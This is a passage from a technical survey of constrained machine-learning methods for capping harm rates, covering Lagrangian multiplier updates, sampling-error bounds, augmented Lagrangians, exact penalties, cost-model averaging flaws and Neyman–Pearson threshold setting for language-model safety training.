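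The algorithm of Chamon and colleagues reuses its sample at every step, so their theorem includes sampling error. In one of their experiments, a classifier predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and the constraint allowed the predicted rate for any racial group to be at most one percentage point above the overall rate. After 1,000 passes over the training data, the rate for African-Americans on test data was 1.5 points above the overall rate. Sampling error may not explain all of the excess, because training used a smooth approximation to the predicted rate.

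Many training runs fall between the two cases. During the first pass over a dataset, each batch is fresh if the developer measures the slack before training on it. From the second pass on, the developer measures the slack on data the model has already trained on.

### A second dataset for the multiplier

For developers who can't keep drawing new data, Cotter and colleagues propose splitting the data in two. They train the model on one half and update the multipliers using the model's constraint costs on the other half, the validation set. The model then depends on the validation set only through the multipliers, so with one constraint, the validation set influences even a billion-parameter network through a single number.

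To turn this into a theorem, they round the multipliers to a finite grid and assume a deterministic training procedure that always returns the same model for the same multiplier. The training half then fixes the entire list of possible models before anyone looks at the validation half, and the union bound applies to that list. For m constraints with costs between 0 and 1, the validation error is at most

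√( [m ln(10/ω) + ln(2m/δ)] / (2n) ),

where n is the size of the validation set and ω is the optimisation tolerance. With one constraint, ω = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is 7.3 points for 1,000 validation prompts and 0.73 points for 100,000, however large the network.

Cotter and colleagues use weights that add up to 1, with a weight w on the loss and the rest on the constraints. For one constraint, the ordinary multiplier λ corresponds to w = 1/(1 + λ). The excess over the cap is at most the validation error plus ω divided by the average w. At λ = 20, the second term is 21ω, or 21 points for ω = 0.01. Reducing it to 0.1 points requires ω = 0.00005. This raises the validation error at 100,000 prompts only from 0.73 to 0.89 points, because ω is inside a logarithm. But the number of steps in the theorem grows as 1/ω² and comes to about 2.2 billion.

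Splitting the data protects the cap more than it protects performance. The bound on lost performance still includes the uniform error on the training half, multiplied by about 1/w. Cotter and colleagues can guarantee in advance that w stays away from zero only if the training and validation errors add up to less than the Slater margin, which they won't for a large network and a 1% cap. But a developer can read w from the run. The true costs remain close to the validation costs whatever w is, so the developer will at least be able to see a violation.

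They also prove a version that replaces the ideal training procedure with gradient descent and needs no grid. This version requires the loss and constraint functions used in training to be strongly convex in the parameters, which excludes neural networks.

In their experiments, Cotter and colleagues updated the model and the multipliers together, a procedure that has no guarantee. They generated 1,000 points from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions and trained classifiers to tell which distribution each point came from, subject to a recall of at least 97%. Recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. One method used separate datasets for the model and the multipliers, while the baseline used all the data for both. Over ten random splits, the two-dataset method consistently came closer to meeting the constraint on test data but was slightly less accurate. It helped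 most for the largest network, which had 100 hidden units, and least for linear models.

The theorem fails for this practical version because a network trained in small steps depends on the multiplier's entire history, and the number of possible histories is enormous. A developer can limit that number by revealing less of the validation data. Suppose each update uses only one bit, whether the measured cost is above or below the cap, and moves λ up or down by a fixed amount. With the training data and random seeds fixed, 100 updates allow at most 2¹⁰⁰ histories. For 100,000 validation prompts, a union bound over these histories gives an error of 1.9 points. Although this is too coarse for a 1% cap, the bound holds for any network size and training method, including ordinary gradient descent.

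### When training misses the minimum

The theorems' performance guarantees all depend on ρ, the distance between each trained model and the minimum of the Lagrangian. Nobody can measure ρ for a neural network, since that would require knowing the minimum. Chamon and colleagues argue that the inner problem is no harder than ordinary training with a penalty, where ample evidence shows that gradient descent finds good solutions.

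The inner problem is intractable in the worst case. *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (2020) sets up a game in which the opponent also chooses how to reweight the training examples, so that the classifier stays fair when the data shift. To find the best response, the player who chooses the classifier must solve a classification problem with a different cost for each example. This problem is NP-hard in general, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, though the paper notes that several fast heuristics work well in practice.

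Training the model fully at every step also takes too much computation, so developers usually take one gradient step on the model, or make one pass over the data, between multiplier updates. Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantees no longer hold in this case. The example from the opening section, with loss cos x, cost sin x and a cap of 0.5, shows what can go wrong.

With exact minimisation, the multiplier settles near 1, training returns x = π/2 half the time and x = 0 the other half, and the randomised model has a cost and a loss of 0.5 each. If training instead takes gradient steps of the same size as the multiplier's, starting from λ = 0 and any x above zero, reducing the loss moves x up to π/2 before λ has grown enough to stop it. The cost is at its maximum there, so changing x slightly has almost no effect on it, and the gradient of the Lagrangian is −1 for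 every λ. The model stays at a cost of 1, twice the cap, while λ rises forever.

The summation argument still holds in this failure. The multiplier rises by 0.5η per step, so λ_T/(ηT) approaches 0.5, the true violation. A multiplier that keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps is therefore a sign that training isn't reaching feasible models. If λ_T/(ηT) is small, the average measured cost is at most slightly above the cap, even if the inner training was poor. The run provides no comparable check on the loss.

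*Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm with Last iterate Convergence Guarantees for Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Boob and Khalafi, 2024) uses one loop of gradient steps to solve convex problems. It shows that the excess loss and the violation both shrink as 1/√K after K gradient evaluations, or as 1/K if the objective is strongly convex. The method allows noise in the objective's gradients but evaluates the constraints exactly. To constrain a harm rate, it would need the full fixed dataset at each step, and the error from estimating the rate on that dataset would remain.

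For nonconvex problems, Boob and Khalafi cite 1/√K as the best-known rate for reaching an approximate Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point when the constraints satisfy a certain condition. At a KKT point, the model meets the cap, the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero, and the multiplier is zero unless the cost is exactly at the cap. These conditions are local and don't compare the loss with P*. In the cosine example, x = 0 with λ = 0 is a KKT point because it meets the cap and the cosine is flat there. Its loss is 1, the highest possible, while P* ≈ 0.87.

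*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) still assumes an inner solver accurate to within ρ. Its convergence theorem guarantees that the average Lagrangian over the run is within 2ρ of the sampled dual optimum if the step size is small enough and the run is long enough. The theorem bounds only this value and, as the paper notes, doesn't establish the feasibility or performance of any trained model. In the paper's experiments, single stochastic gradient steps produced feasible models with good losses, but the paper doesn't prove a guarantee for such steps.

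### A multiplier that rises and falls

Chamon and colleagues also tested single-pass training on image classification, using a ResNet18 (a convolutional network with 18 layers) and CIFAR-10 (a standard dataset of small images in ten classes). With ordinary training, the network classified 85.4% of test images correctly. When an attacker changed each pixel by at most 1% of its range, accuracy fell below 15%.

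The usual defence, adversarial training, trains on attacked images instead of clean ones. It raised accuracy under attack up to fourfold but lowered accuracy on clean images. Chamon and colleagues minimised the loss on clean images while capping the loss on attacked ones, updating the multiplier once per pass over the data. Their classifier was considerably more robust than the ordinary one and more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained one. Their method took two to five times as many passes as adversarial training, depending on how hard the cap was to meet.

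In the run that Chamon and colleagues plot, the multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. A fixed penalty can't change like this. A weight of 200 would have kept the attacked images dominant to the end, and it isn't clear that a weight of 0.5 would have produced a robust model at all. They suggest that the constraint first guides the network to a region where good solutions are also robust, after which the network needs little further pressure.

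They tested this by continuing to train the constrained network on clean images alone. It lost some robustness but remained more robust than a network trained on clean images from a random start. The result of gradient descent therefore depends on its starting point, whereas the result of an exact inner solver would depend only on the current multiplier.

The experiment supports the method but doesn't test the theorem. Training used one pass, whereas the theorem requires near-exact minimisation. It updated the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, so the simple sum no longer gives a bound on the average slack from the final multiplier. To save time, training used a weaker attack than testing, so the cap applied to easier images than those in the test. Chamon and colleagues also chose the cap by trial and error to get the robustness they wanted, so the results show a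 good tradeoff between the two kinds of accuracy rather than compliance with a limit fixed in advance.

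## Guarantees for the single model that is deployed

The average guarantee covers a randomised model, which few developers would want to deploy. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, object that the developer must store a growing set of models, and that random draws make individual decisions harder to explain. In a convex problem, the developer can average the models' parameters instead, but this can fail in a nonconvex one. In the cosine example, exact training returns two parameters whose average is x = π/4. The cost there is 0.71, well over the cap of 0.5 that the randomised model meets.

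Most developers therefore deploy the last model from the run. Getting one feasible, near-optimal model from a solution for the multipliers is called primal recovery, and even an exact solution to the dual problem may not be enough to do it.

### Two caps and three models

Suppose a developer caps two kinds of harm at 3% each and has three models to choose from.

| Model | Loss | First harm | Second harm | Lagrangian |
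|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5% | 0% | 0.02λ₁ − 0.03λ₂ |
| B | 0 | 0% | 5% | −0.03λ₁ + 0.02λ₂ |
| C | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 − 0.03λ₁ − 0.03λ₂ |

Only C is feasible, so P* = 1. The Lagrangians of A and B sum to −0.01(λ₁ + λ₂), so at least one is negative unless both multipliers are zero. The best multipliers are therefore zero, which gives a dual value of 0. At those multipliers, A and B both minimise the Lagrangian, and each exceeds one of the caps by two percentage points. C's Lagrangian is 1, so exact training never returns C, the only feasible model.

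A primal-dual run with a step size of 30 alternates between A and B forever, while the multipliers switch between (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6). Every model in the run exceeds one cap, and the step at which the run stops determines only which cap that is. The average over the run still looks good, with a rate of 2.5% for each harm and a loss of 0, and the bound on the violation from the final multiplier shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

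The example needs two caps. At the best multipliers, some weighted average of the minimisers' slacks is zero or negative for every constraint. If there is only one cap, at least one minimiser must therefore satisfy it, as model B did in the earlier two-model example. With two caps, the average slack can be zero or negative for both even though no minimiser satisfies both.

Chamon and colleagues' theorem guarantees at least one near-feasible minimiser for any number of constraints. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because it breaks the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires each mixture to have a trainable model close to it, and the margin to be larger than the approximation error Mν. In the example, an equal mixture of A and C has a loss of 0.5, while every single model has a loss of 0 or 1, so Mν is at least 0.5. The largest margin available is 0.03, which is too small to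 meet the second requirement.

### How often single models break a constraint

Elenter and colleagues measured the problem on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, with a small neural network that predicts who will reoffend. The constraints require that the prediction barely change, on average, when only a defendant's recorded gender or race changes.

After accuracy settled about halfway through training, the network violated each constraint except one in 30–45% of iterations. It violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations shown. Similarly, if four constraints were each violated independently 40% of the time, at least one would be violated 87% of the time, so a run with many constraints may contain few feasible models. A developer could save a model from the remaining 15% of iterations, but choosing it by its measured costs would again require the union bound. The three-model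 example has no feasible model to save.

### A bound on every minimiser

Elenter and colleagues go on to bound the violation of every model that minimises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers, so it doesn't matter which one training returns. They compare the trained network with the best function in a larger convex space. For one constraint, the main argument has three steps:

1. Assume that the loss is strongly convex in the model's outputs, with constant μ. For each multiplier λ, a single function φ then minimises the Lagrangian, and any function at distance r from φ has a Lagrangian at least μr²/2 higher.
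2. Some network is within ν of φ, so its Lagrangian is at most (1 + λ)Mν higher. A network that minimises the Lagrangian does at least as well.
3. Every minimising network is therefore within √(2(1 + λ)Mν/μ) of φ, and its cost differs from that of φ by at most M times this distance.

The function φ may itself be slightly over the cap, because the best multiplier for networks differs from the best multiplier for functions. The curvature of the dual function over the larger space controls this second error. Strong curvature keeps the two multipliers close together, and a slope that changes slowly keeps the difference in cost small. Adding both errors gives

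excess over the cap ≤ M [1 + (Mβ/(σμ))(1 + λ)] √(2(1 + λ)Mν/μ).

Here β is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss and cost, σ measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the best function, and λ is the larger of the two multipliers.

Because ν is under a square root, halving the bound on the excess requires a fourfold improvement in approximation. With Mν at 0.04 percentage points and a multiplier of 7.5, the bound on the duality gap was only 0.003, but the bound on the excess for the same network is 78 percentage points if we set the other constants to 1. Lowering that to 0.1 points would require an Mν of about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The theorem explains why richer models should break constraints by less, but it doesn't certify any particular network.

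The assumptions rule out the three-model example in two ways. Under a strongly convex loss, an equal mixture of A and B would have a lower Lagrangian than either, and a rich class would contain a model close to that mixture. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is convex in the model's outputs. A language model's expected reward is linear in its answer probabilities, so it has no curvature, although a KL penalty adds some. The theorem also assumes that the constraints respond independently to changes in the best function. Elenter and colleagues concede that this condition is not straightforward to satisfy.

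They leave sampling error to later work. If we carry this error, e, through the three steps, the Mν under the square root becomes Mν + 2e. Since e shrinks like 1/√n with n samples, halving its contribution after the square root would take sixteen times as many samples, though a finer argument might give a better rate.

The convergence result holds even when slack measurements are noisy and training misses the minimum by ρ. It applies to the model at the multiplier with the highest dual value in the run, which may not be the last multiplier.

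In the experiments, the last model and the randomised model had similar accuracy and violated the constraints to a similar degree. This is compatible with the 85% figure if most of the violations were small. When Elenter and colleagues gave the network a richer representation, the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten. They varied richness by compressing the inputs with a random linear map. This changes both the information the network receives and the functions it can compute, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of ν.

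### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian adds a squared term to the constant price that the ordinary one puts on the slack. For one constraint with slack s, *AL-CoLe* uses

- ℓ(θ) + λs + αs² if s is at least −λ/(2α), and
- ℓ(θ) − λ²/(4α) if s is lower.

The weight α is positive, and a model that is already far below the cap gains nothing by going lower.

In the three-model example with both multipliers at zero, A and B now have a value of 0.0004α, while C still has a value of 1, so training returns C once α exceeds 2,500. In the cosine example, with λ ≈ 0.58 and any α above about 2.31, the minimum is exactly at the best feasible model, x = π/6, and the duality gap of 0.37 disappears.

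The method finds the best single model, which can be much worse than the best mixture. C has a loss of 1, whereas an equal mixture of A and B meets both caps with a loss of 0.

*AL-CoLe* proves that the gap is zero if the loss is bounded below, the loss and costs vary continuously with the parameters, and the models that come close to meeting the caps with a good loss form a compact set. A developer can meet the last condition by limiting the size of the weights. The paper then shows that the solution of the sampled problem minimises the sampled augmented Lagrangian, exceeds each cap by at most e, and has a loss that differs from P* by at most

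(2 + λ)e + αme².

Here m is the number of constraints, λ is the sum of the multipliers, and λ and α are each the larger of their values in the true and sampled problems. The approximation error Mν no longer appears, and the paper concludes that constrained problems are PACC learnable rather than just near-PACC learnable.

That conclusion holds only if λ and α stay bounded as the sample grows. The paper's assumptions guarantee finite values for each sample but no common limit. Take the earlier pair of assistants, where the better one has a harm rate exactly at the cap and a loss lower by 0.06. If the sample puts its harm rate above the cap by t, closing the gap requires α to be at least 0.06/t². Since t is at most e, the term αe² is at least 0.06 however large the sample is. The augmented Lagrangian solves the sampled problem exactly, so it also inherits the failures of ECRM. (Two isolated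 models don't meet the paper's smoothness conditions, but a smooth class with two well-separated good regions could behave in much the same way.)

To guarantee finite multipliers, *AL-CoLe* also assumes that the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent and that the Lagrangian curves upward at the optimum in every direction that keeps those constraints fixed. Transformers generally violate the second assumption. In an attention layer, doubling one weight matrix and halving another can leave every output unchanged, so the Lagrangian is flat in that direction. Finite multipliers may still exist, because the assumption is sufficient but not necessary, though the theorem doesn't show that they do.

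The result for the last model also requires that training come ever closer to the global minimum of the augmented Lagrangian, and that α end up above its critical value by a fixed amount. (When α is exactly 2,500, A, B and C tie.) Large-scale training can't guarantee that it will approach the global minimum. In the cosine example, a model at x = π/2 stays there for every α, just as it did for every λ.

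Squaring the slack also lets measurement noise increase the objective. For a model with a 1% harm rate, a slack measured on 100 answers has a variance of about 0.0001. With α = 2,500, this noise alone can add up to 0.25 to the objective.

The paper compares the two methods on COMPAS, with the same kind of fairness constraints as Elenter and colleagues. Flipping the recorded gender changed 7.6% of the last model's predictions with the ordinary Lagrangian and 1.5% with the augmented one, which also had slightly higher test accuracy. Randomising over the ordinary method's models performed comparably to the augmented method's last model, so most of the improvement probably comes from removing oscillation. Both methods used the same step size, and a smaller one might have reduced the ordinary method's oscillations too.

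### Optimistic updates

The multiplier often oscillates because each update reacts to the model as it was one step ago. For example, in a game where one player picks x to raise the product xy and the other picks y to lower it, the solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by about 1.005, and after 1,000 steps they are 145 times as far away as at the start.

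*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) reduces this rotation by updating each side against a prediction of the other's next step. The simplest version replaces the latest gradient g with 2g − g′, where g′ is the previous gradient. If the slack has fallen from two points to one, the update treats it as zero, so the multiplier stops rising before it overshoots.

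Their main theorem assumes that the developer can choose any randomised policy, the objective includes a KL penalty, the Slater margin is positive, and the reference policy gives every possible answer a positive probability. It gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the current policy and the best one plus the squared error in the multipliers. This bound shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

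This guarantee applies to the last policy in the run, without averaging. Its harm rate differs from that of the best policy by at most √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.000002 between them limits the difference to 0.1 percentage points. The three-model problem also disappears in this policy space, because the space includes a single policy that answers like A half the time and like B the other half.

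The developer can easily add the KL penalty, but the theorem also requires an exact update of the probability of every possible answer. For trainable policies, Li and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The bound on the neighbourhood's size contains the error in each update divided by p², where p is a lower limit on the probability of any answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the least likely 500-token answer has a probability below 10⁻²³⁴⁹, so the bound is useless for a language model unless the updates are almost exact.

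Another limitation of the proof is that it treats the set of trainable policies as convex, while the stated assumption is only that the set of parameters is convex. For neural networks, convex parameters don't guarantee convex policies, because a single network generally can't reproduce a mixture of networks exactly.

Li and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model with seven billion parameters, using learned scores for helpfulness and safety. They applied the 2g − g′ rule to the multiplier and trained the model itself with a standard reinforcement learning method. They deliberately chose large step sizes to make the ordinary version unstable. By the end of training, the optimistic version met the safety constraint with competitive rewards, while the ordinary version was less safe. The experiment suggests that the rule can work even with poorly chosen settings, but it doesn't show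 how much the rule helps a developer who has tuned the ordinary method well.

### Exact penalties

A developer can also drop the multiplier updates and charge a fixed weight w for the excess alone:

minimise ℓ(θ) + w · max(0, C(θ) − c).

Unlike an ordinary penalty, this one stops pushing the cost down once the model meets the cap. That is enough to solve the cosine example, where any w above 1.73 gives exactly x = π/6. In the three-model example, with a separate penalty for each harm, any w above 50 makes C the minimiser.

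*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) uses this penalty for language models. In terms of a loss between 0 and B, its argument is that the best feasible model incurs no penalty, so the minimiser's loss plus its penalty is at most P*, which is at most B. The minimiser's loss is therefore at most P*, and its excess over the cap is at most B/w. When B = 1, a weight of 1,000 keeps the excess to at most 0.1 percentage points.

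Pandit and colleagues prove that the policy exceeds the constraint limit by at most ε when the weight is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible size of the reward, although they describe the method as guaranteeing feasibility. Their proof assumes that the best feasible policy's expected reward isn't negative. If rewards can lie between −R and R, the same argument requires a weight of at least 2R/ε.

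The minimiser is exactly feasible if the duality gap is zero and w is larger than the best multiplier λ*. A model with positive slack s then has a penalised loss ℓ + ws strictly higher than ℓ + λ*s, which is at least D* = P*, so an infeasible model can't be the minimiser. If the developer can use any randomised policy, with a 1% cap, B = 1 and κ = 0.008, a weight above 125 is enough. A single network may have a positive gap and need a larger weight, or no finite weight may work.

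The bound B/w holds without convexity, smoothness or a safety margin, provided that a feasible model exists and training reaches the global minimum of the penalised loss. Large-scale training can't guarantee reaching that minimum. A large weight also makes training harder, because the gradient jumps whenever the model crosses the cap. In practice, Pandit and colleagues replace R/ε with a fixed, moderate weight chosen by experiment, so their theorem doesn't certify the models they train.

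When batches are small, the penalty can be on or off when it shouldn't be. Suppose the developer enforces a 1% cap on harmful answers with 100 answers per step. A model with a true harm rate of 2% produces at most one harmful answer in 40% of batches, which leaves the penalty off. A model with a true rate of 0.5% triggers the penalty in 9% of batches. Larger batches make both errors less frequent.

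In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, Pandit and colleagues' model had a win rate of 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness against Safe RLHF, which adjusts its multiplier during training. They changed both the cost model and the penalty, so we can't tell from these figures how much the penalty contributed.

The same penalty has a more practical guarantee when the developer applies it to answers instead of model weights. For each prompt, the system draws N answers, scores each by its reward minus w times its excess cost, and returns the one with the highest score. Comparing these N scores is enough to find the global optimum. If at least one answer is within the cost limit and has a non-negative reward, and w is at least R/ε, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε. If half of all answers to a prompt are within the limit, the chance that ten independent draws include none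 of them is about 0.1%. Pandit and colleagues report that more than 90% of responses were safe with N = 10, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. The guarantee applies to the cost model's score for each answer, so the system can still return an answer that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

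## Average costs, harm rates and imperfect judges

The guarantees so far bound the average of the developer's chosen cost. That average equals the harm rate only if the cost is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a response is harmful. Developers of language models more often constrain a cost model's average score, and an assistant can satisfy that constraint with a harm rate far above 1%.

### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

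Suppose the cost model gives safe answers negative scores and harmful answers positive ones, and the developer requires an average score of at most zero. If 95% of answers score −1 and 5% score +10, the average is −0.45, so the assistant meets the constraint with a harm rate of 5%. More generally, if no answer scores below −L and every harmful answer scores at least h, the constraint only guarantees a harm rate of at most L/(L + h). With L = 1, this bound is 9% for h = 10 but 91% for h = 0.1.

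Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. The cost models they describe are trained partly on answers labeled safe or unsafe, and this part of the training treats the score as the log-odds that an answer is unsafe. Lowering one answer's score from −5 to −10 cuts its predicted chance of being unsafe from 0.7% to almost zero. In the average score, this cancels an increase from 0 to +5 for another answer, which raises that answer's predicted chance of being unsafe from 50% to 99%.

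Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), counts each negative cost as zero before averaging. It maximises reward minus λ times the average of max(0, cost) over answers. In the example, this average is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 instead of −0.45. The penalty of Pandit and colleagues, described earlier, averages the costs before taking the maximum with zero, so here it is zero. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety in expectation and not for each sample. The order also affects estimation, since a batch gives an unbiased estimate of RePO's average but overestimates Pandit and colleagues' penalty on average.

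At each step, RePO splits a batch by the sign of the cost. Safe answers train the model for helpfulness alone. Unsafe answers train it on helpfulness minus λ times the cost, all divided by 1 + λ. The weight λ then increases by an amount proportional to the batch's average of max(0, cost), up to a fixed ceiling, and never falls. λ isn't a multiplier in the usual sense. The average of max(0, cost) can't go below zero, so a constraint that holds it at zero has no Slater margin, and the bound B/κ on the multiplier is infinite.

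Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with RePO and compared it with a model trained from the same starting point using Safe RLHF, under an average-cost constraint. The Safe RLHF model had an average cost of −12.50, far below the limit of zero, yet the cost model scored 9.4% of its answers as unsafe. The RePO model had an average cost of −13.85, with 3.9% of answers scored unsafe. On a Llama model with three billion parameters, the unsafe share was 23.3% with Safe RLHF and 8.5% with RePO. RePO doesn't let the developer set a maximum unsafe rate. In theory it aims for zero unsafe answers, but the developer can learn the actual rate only by measuring it.

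### Caps on rates and tails

To cap the harm rate itself, the developer can replace the score with an indicator that is 1 when the score is above zero and 0 otherwise. Requiring the indicator's average to be at most 0.01 is the same as requiring the 99% quantile of the score to be at most zero. This cap treats a mildly harmful answer and a catastrophic one alike.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), on safe reinforcement learning, defines the CVaR of a cost at level ε as the average over the worst share ε of outcomes. In the example above, CVaR is 10 at the 5% level and 4.5 at the 10% level, where half of the worst tenth scores −1. The average of the worst 1% is at least as high as the 99% quantile, so if CVaR at the 1% level is at most zero, the harm rate is at most 1%. A standard formula connects CVaR with RePO:

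CVaR = the minimum over t of t + (average of max(0, cost − t)) / ε.

Setting t = 0 shows that CVaR at the 1% level is at most 100 times RePO's average. Estimating the tail takes many samples, because at the 1% level only ten of 1,000 sampled answers enter the average. The estimation error also has no general bound unless the developer knows the highest possible cost.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that an average can miss rare harm because most generated text is normal. It uses risk measures that are weighted averages of quantiles, a family that includes the mean, single quantiles and CVaR. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR to the lowest rewards instead of the highest costs, so it targets the worst responses without capping harm.

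*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires the trained model's cost to exceed each threshold no more often than a reference model's does. This controls the rates at all thresholds at once, but only relative to the reference model, so if the reference model's harm rate is 5%, the trained model's may be 5% too. Tail constraints may also reduce performance, and *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) studies when reinforcement learning can control the tail without giving up reward.

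### Rates and surrogates

A rate is hard to train on when the model's output is a fixed decision. Suppose a filter gives each message a score f and blocks it if f is above zero, and the developer wants the filter to block at most 1% of harmless messages. A slight change in the filter's parameters shifts the scores slightly but usually moves none of them across zero. So the measured rate is flat almost everywhere, with occasional jumps, and its gradient can't guide training.

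Developers usually replace the indicator with a smooth surrogate. A sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), can underestimate or overestimate the rate. If the filter blocks 1.9% of messages, all with f = 0.1, and gives the rest very low scores, the average sigmoid is only 1.0%. If the filter blocks nothing but gives every message a score of −3, the average is 4.7%. The hinge function, max(0, 1 + f), is never below the indicator, so a filter whose average hinge is within the cap also has a rate within the cap. But the hinge can be far too strict, since a filter that scores every message at −0.9 blocks nothing and has an average hinge of 10%.

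The developer needs a gradient to update the model, but only the constraint's value to update the multiplier, and they can get that value by counting. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) uses this in the proxy-Lagrangian, which trains the model on the surrogate and the multiplier on the true rate. When the true rate is below the cap, the constraint's weight in the model's loss falls, even if the surrogate is still above the cap.

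The model and the multiplier now have different objectives, so the usual argument about zero-sum games no longer applies. In the proxy-Lagrangian, one player chooses the model and the other chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1, one for the loss and one for each constraint. The second player gains from putting weight on violated constraints and moves weight to the loss when the constraints hold. It must also meet a stronger condition than in the ordinary game, which is that no rule for replacing one choice with another wherever it occurred would have improved its result much over the whole run. The final randomised model draws each saved model with a probability proportional to the weight on the loss at the step when it was saved.

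Write w for the average weight on the loss, and r₁ and r₂ for how much the model player and the weight player could still have gained on average. The theorem then states that

- the true rate exceeds each cap by at most r₂/w, and
- the loss is at most (r₁ + r₂)/w above that of the best model that meets the surrogate constraints.

The second bound compares the result only with models that meet the stricter surrogate constraints, so Cotter and colleagues concede that the guarantee is no better than the one from using the surrogate for both players. A small margin loosens this bound too. If the safest model meets the surrogate constraint by 0.008 and losses lie between 0 and 1, w may be as low as 0.008, which multiplies both errors by about 126. The theorem also requires convex surrogates or a near-exact minimiser, so it doesn't cover gradient steps on a neural network.

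They tested the method on census data, training linear models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people), the model had to identify high earners at no less than 95% of the overall rate. Without constraints, the test error was 14.2%, but the model identified Black high earners at only 81.6% of the overall rate. With hinge surrogates for both players, that figure rose to 111%, and the error rose to 15.5%. The proxy-Lagrangian kept the error at 14.2% and met the constraints on the training data, but on test data it reached only 94.4% for women and 94.9% for Black people. The surrogate was stricter than the true constraint, which had accidentally provided a safety margin against sampling error. A developer who switches to the true rate needs to add a margin deliberately.

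Each of the two constrained models in this comparison is a mixture of three models, chosen from 100 that the developers saved during training. Cotter and colleagues choose the mixture with a linear program that minimises the average loss subject to the measured constraints. For m constraints, the best mixture needs at most m + 1 models, so two are enough for a single cap. If every saved model's measured rate is within e of its true rate, then every mixture's measured rate is also within e of its true rate. The union bound therefore has to cover only the saved models, not the infinitely many mixtures of them.

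### Neyman–Pearson classification

Statisticians have studied the problem of capping a single error rate for much longer. In Neyman–Pearson (NP) classification, the developer of a two-class classifier minimises one kind of error (type II) while capping the other (type I) at a level α. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) traces the theory to Cannon and colleagues, who gave a relaxed guarantee in 2002.

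*Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) requires strict control of the type I error, which means tightening the constraint on the sample. The paper shows that the resulting increase in type II error may not vanish even as the tightening shrinks to zero. The same thing happens with the earlier pair of assistants when the better one is exactly at the cap. A convex surrogate helps because averaging two classifiers' scores gives a surrogate error no higher than the average of their surrogate errors, and this provides the intermediate choices that the mixing argument needs.

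A later method works with any classifier that produces a score. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) introduced it as an umbrella algorithm, and *Imbalanced classification* (2020) describes how it sets the threshold from ranked scores:

1. Set aside n examples of the class that the cap protects, none of them used in training.
2. Rank them by score and place the threshold so that k of them are above it, and therefore misclassified.
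3. Choose the largest k for which n draws with error probability α would produce k or fewer errors with probability at most δ.

For α = 1% and n = 1,000, a developer who lets the sample error rate equal the cap would set k = 10, and the true error would have a 58% probability of exceeding 1%. The algorithm allows k = 4, which lowers that probability to about 3%. The limit would also be 4 for a single model fixed in advance. Choosing among many thresholds does not require a union bound, because the thresholds are ordered and lowering one can only add errors.

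A developer could use this algorithm to set a filter that withholds answers with high cost scores. If 5% of an assistant's answers are harmful without the filter, letting through at most a fifth of the harmful ones brings the rate down to 1% or less. Certifying that the filter meets this limit takes as few as 14 harmful answers if it catches them all, and finding 14 takes about 280 labelled answers. The developer would also need an upper bound on the unfiltered harm rate. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) extends the approach to control both kinds of error at once by letting the classifier decline to decide on some inputs.

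### Sampled answers and rare harm

A language model doesn't need a surrogate because it samples its answers. A small change in its parameters makes harmful answers slightly more or less likely, so the true harm rate changes smoothly even though each verdict is yes or no. The policy gradient uses this fact:

gradient of C(θ) = the average over sampled answers of cost × gradient of log p(answer).

Training therefore needs only the verdict on each answer, not the verdict's derivative. If the model always outputs the most likely token, the gradient is zero again, and the model may exceed a cap that it meets when sampling.

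The gradient estimate has high variance because, with a cost of 0 or 1, only harmful answers contribute to the average. At a harm rate of 1%, 37% of batches of 100 answers contain no harmful answer, and at 0.1%, 90% contain none. Estimating the gradient with a relative error of 10% takes at least about 100 harmful answers, as does measuring the harm rate itself. At a harm rate of 1%, that means 10,000 answers. Subtracting a baseline from the cost, the standard way to reduce variance, hardly helps because most of the noise comes from the harmful answers.

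Sampling more from risky prompts reduces the number of answers needed. If all the harm is in a topic that makes up 5% of prompts, and the assistant answers a fifth of those harmfully, the developer can sample only that topic and multiply the measured harm rate by 0.05. About 500 answers are then enough, instead of 10,000 drawn from all prompts. Using a cost model's raw scores can also reduce the variance, because every answer contributes to the estimate, but averaging them again lets low scores on safe answers offset high scores on harmful ones.

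### What a judge's errors do to the cap

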